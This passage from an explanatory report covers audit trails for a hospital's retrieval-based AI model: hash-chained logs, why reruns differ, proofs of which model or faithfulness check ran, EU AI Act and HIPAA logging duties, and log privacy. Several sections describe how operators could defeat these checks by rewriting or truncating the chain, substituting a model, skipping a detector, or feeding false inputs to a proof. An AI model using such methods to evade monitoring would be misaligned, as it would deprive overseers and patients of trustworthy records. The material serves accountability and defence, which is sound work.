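Without the prompt, an auditor would see that the filter had blocked P3 and might conclude that the model had guessed the date. The prompt shows another way the model could have got it. The prompt doesn't mention how common the pump is, so it doesn't explain claim (d). That claim probably came from parametric memory, but the log can't prove it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another. Likewise, the list of retrieved passages shows that the model had P2 when it wrote claim (b), but not that it used P2, so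 the list can't establish citation faithfulness.

The list of rejected passages depends on where the system enforces permissions. If a filter removes P3 before the search, the system never compares P3 with the question and has no rejection to record. The log then needs to include the filter's rule and the version of the permission list so that an auditor can work out what the filter excluded.

A log of individual answers also does not record changes to the system. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that drafts notes after patients' visits. Months after its launch, a safety office finds delays in following up abnormal test results. Investigators need to know which model version and prompt template were active at each visit, who approved them, and how often doctors accepted a draft with almost no edits. In many organisations, that information is scattered across supplier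 documents, configuration files and emails.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted a simulated attack in an AI agent's log and looked for the safety check it had triggered. A plain text search returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. The researchers chose the incidents and queries themselves, so the gap may be smaller in a real investigation.

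### Hash chains

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code. Changing one letter of the record gives a completely different code, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to construct another record with the same code. In a hash chain, each code depends on the new record and on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record, H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The codes in this example are invented and shortened; SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64-character codes.

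| Entry | Record | Calculation | Stored code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An investigator asks about the recall, and the system saves a summary | H(0000, r₁) | 7c1e |
| 2 | The nurse receives an answer containing "27 February" | H(7c1e, r₂) | a93f |
| 3 | An administrator deletes the saved summary | H(a93f, r₃) | 52d0 |

Suppose the administrator later removes the date from entry 2. A program that recalculates the codes, as *AuditWeave* (2026) describes, gets e41b instead of a93f and can report that entry 2 fails. If the administrator replaces the stored code with e41b, entry 3 fails instead, because its code depends on a93f. If the administrator recalculates entry 3's code too, the chain is consistent again, but it no longer ends in 52d0.

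Only someone who already has 52d0 from another source can notice. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for AI systems that design genomes, reports this weakness in its own log. One administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, and so could rewrite the log from any point onwards. Removing entries from the end is even simpler, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. An outside auditor therefore needs the latest code and the number of entries.

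Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them. It did not reveal changes to the last entry, because no later entry existed to expose them. It also failed to detect any forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different auditors. Storing a combined code for each batch of 100 events made changes to the last entry detectable, and publishing those codes on a blockchain made forks detectable.

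Recording an event added little overhead, taking a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Publishing the codes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network, at the prices the researchers assumed. A hospital that already has a trusted auditor can send the codes to that auditor instead of using a blockchain. Keeping copies inside the organisation gives weaker protection. Dzialo's system spreads its log over three departments, but Dzialo concedes that this protection is "theatrical" if one person controls all three copies.

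A hash chain proves that the records are the ones that produced the known final code, in that order. It doesn't prove that the first entry was accurate, so if the system recorded the wrong user there, the chain preserves the mistake. It also can't prove that the log is complete, because an answer that bypassed the recorder leaves no gap in the chain.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An auditor who asks the question again, instead of relying on a stored answer, may get a different one. By the time of the audit, the hospital may have deleted P4, changed the nurse's role or received a new model from its supplier. Even if the hospital reverses these changes, the answer may differ because most systems choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature.

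At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, but the answer can still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the batch's size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. The order matters because computers round the result of each addition. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. When "4 March" and "1 March" are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which date the model writes, and the rest of the answer depends on that date.

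Batching may not be the only cause. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites experiments in which outputs differed even when the model handled one request at a time, with zero temperature and a fixed random seed (the number that determines the random choices). Longer answers also vary more from run to run, according to earlier work cited in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

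Exact repetition is possible but reduces throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab made the calculations independent of batch size and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, with a throughput penalty of about 61.5%. LLM-42 enforces exact repetition only for requests that need it, so the slowdown depends on how many do. A hospital that rents a model over the internet can use these methods only if its supplier offers them.

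The hospital therefore has to store the answer and the exact prompt, along with the model version, settings and seed. The stored answer shows what the nurse read. To help find the cause, an auditor can still rerun the stored prompt many times with and without the saved summary and compare how often "27 February" appears, as in the test for non-interference.

### Proving which model or check ran

The model version in a log is only an unverified claim by the operator. A supplier could have substituted a cheaper model, or the hospital could have skipped the detector and recorded a pass.

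Trusted hardware can give an auditor evidence of which program ran. A protected part of the processor computes and signs a hash of the program it is running, and the auditor compares that hash with the published program's. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using this hardware to run the software that carries out an agent's actions, which would make the recorder harder to bypass. They leave the idea to future work and do not estimate its overhead. An attacker who stole the signing key could still forge the evidence.

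A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical alternative that shows someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. In *LatentAudit*, Yu, Xing and Han (2026) report that proving a whole run of a language model is still too slow to do for each answer as it appears. They prove only a small faithfulness check.

LatentAudit is a detector that uses signals inside the model. It averages the model's internal values for the most distinctive words of the answer into a list of numbers, *a*, and converts the embedding of the retrieved text into a list of the same length, *e*. It then calculates the distance between them:

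D = √( (a − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − e) )

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences that are rare in a set of 200 calibration examples. An answer fails if its distance D exceeds a threshold, which was about 5.4 in one test. The answer "Yes, the therapy reduces mortality" had a distance of 3.2 when the source supported it and 7.8 when the source reported no effect.

| On medical questions, with Llama 3 8B | LatentAudit | GPT-4o as judge |
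|---|---|---|
| AUROC (50 is guessing) | 94.2 | 94.8 |
| Time per answer | 0.77 ms | about 5,300 ms |

These scores probably overstate the detector's performance. The researchers created the unfaithful cases by swapping in documents that contradicted the answer, and planted errors are easier to detect than natural ones. In a harder test, some contexts, like the nurse's, were on topic but lacked part of the evidence. For these, AUROC was 92 to 98 on medical questions but only 82 to 86 on questions that needed facts from two documents. Like other detectors that use internal signals, this one needs an open-weight model.

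Creating the proof takes another 11 to 12 milliseconds, and the rounding it requires hardly changes the detector's accuracy. The paper names two different proof systems for this step, so the timing needs an independent test. The main text puts the cost of publishing a proof on the Arbitrum blockchain at $0.0017 per answer, but the appendix puts it at $1.09. For 1,000 answers a day, the daily cost would be $1.70 or $1,090. The hospital could avoid most of this cost by giving the proofs directly to its auditor.

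The larger limitation is that the proof certifies only the distance calculation, not the model run that supplied the numbers. A dishonest operator could feed in numbers from a different, faithful answer and obtain a valid proof.

### What the law requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and they do not apply yet.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
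|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system | Build it to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The page on Article 19 at artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows the old date of 2 August 2026. Systems already in use on the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

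An assistant that searches recall notices is probably not high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), one intended for emergency triage is high-risk, and must also meet the medical device rules if it qualifies as a medical device. For legal files, Annex III covers systems that help judges research facts and law, but not a law firm's own research tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give further examples.

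Even for high-risk systems, the Act leaves most of the log's contents open. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These fields include the time of each use and the people who verified a match. The article does not mention prompts or retrieved passages, or require protection against tampering. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, data protection law can also override the six-month minimum for keeping logs that applies to deployers.

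In the United States, HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in any system that contains or uses electronic patient data, whether or not AI is involved, and to review those records regularly. It does not specify which fields the logs must contain. HIPAA also requires hospitals to keep certain compliance documents for six years, but it does not plainly state that these include raw access logs.

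An assistant can make an existing access log misleading. If it opens files through a service account, the record system's log names the assistant instead of the person who asked. If it answers from an index or a saved summary, nobody opens the file, so the log doesn't show that the nurse learned about P3. A US hospital would therefore have to link each answer to the person who asked and the files used to produce it.

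### The log as a sensitive collection

Each time an investigator's question retrieved P3, a complete log would store its text, including the patient's name. Anyone who stole the log would have the most relevant passages already sorted by subject. The log would also record what staff asked, which a manager could use to monitor them. Even the entry "P3 (no permission)" reveals that a restricted file on the recall exists.

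The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Ojewale and colleagues therefore advise logging metadata instead of raw text where possible, redacting any raw text that is logged, and recording who reads the log. *KYA* (2026), a system for overseeing AI agents, instead stores the prompts, responses and database commands themselves, on the grounds that regulators need them to reconstruct what an agent did.

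Both positions have merit, because the fields needed to explain the nurse's answer also contain confidential text. A hospital can store that text as plain text, replace it with identifiers and hashes, or encrypt it.

| | Full text | Identifiers and hashes | Sealed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an auditor see what the nurse read? | Yes | Only if a copy survives elsewhere | Yes, with the key |
| Can an auditor find the summary that leaked the date? | Yes | Only if the hospital kept the summary | Yes, with the key |
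| What does a thief get? | Everything | Who asked, when, and which files were involved | The same, unless the thief also gets the keys |
| How does the hospital erase an entry's text? | Delete it from the log | Delete the original, then any identifiers that still point to the patient | Destroy the key |

Hashes are poor protection for short facts such as dates. Anyone who knows how the log writes dates can hash all 366 possible days and see which one matches. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret. Hashes also can't restore lost text. If the administrator has deleted the saved summary, its hash can only confirm that a surviving copy is genuine.

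Sealed logs come closest to meeting both needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't open the rest. But the system derives those keys from a shared key for each batch, and anyone who obtains the shared key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch. Erasure is also harder, because deleting the key for one entry achieves nothing if the hospital can derive it again. The hospital has to save access to the other entries in another way and then destroy the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this procedure satisfies the GDPR.

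The hospital can erase text and still verify the rest of the hash chain if the chain covers a hash of the encrypted text rather than the text itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents, clears encrypted contents at the end of the retention period and leaves the rows in place.

For most answers, such as those based only on P1 and P2, the hospital can log identifiers and hashes, as long as it keeps old versions of the documents and the wording of each answer. It should seal the full text when a restricted file contributed to the prompt or a detector flagged the answer. The nurse's answer meets both conditions. Someone who does not administer the assistant should hold the key, and opening a sealed entry should create a new log entry.

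The hospital then has to decide how long to keep the sealed text. If it destroys the keys after three months, it can still prove to the patient's lawyer that the nurse received an answer on 12 March, but not what she read.
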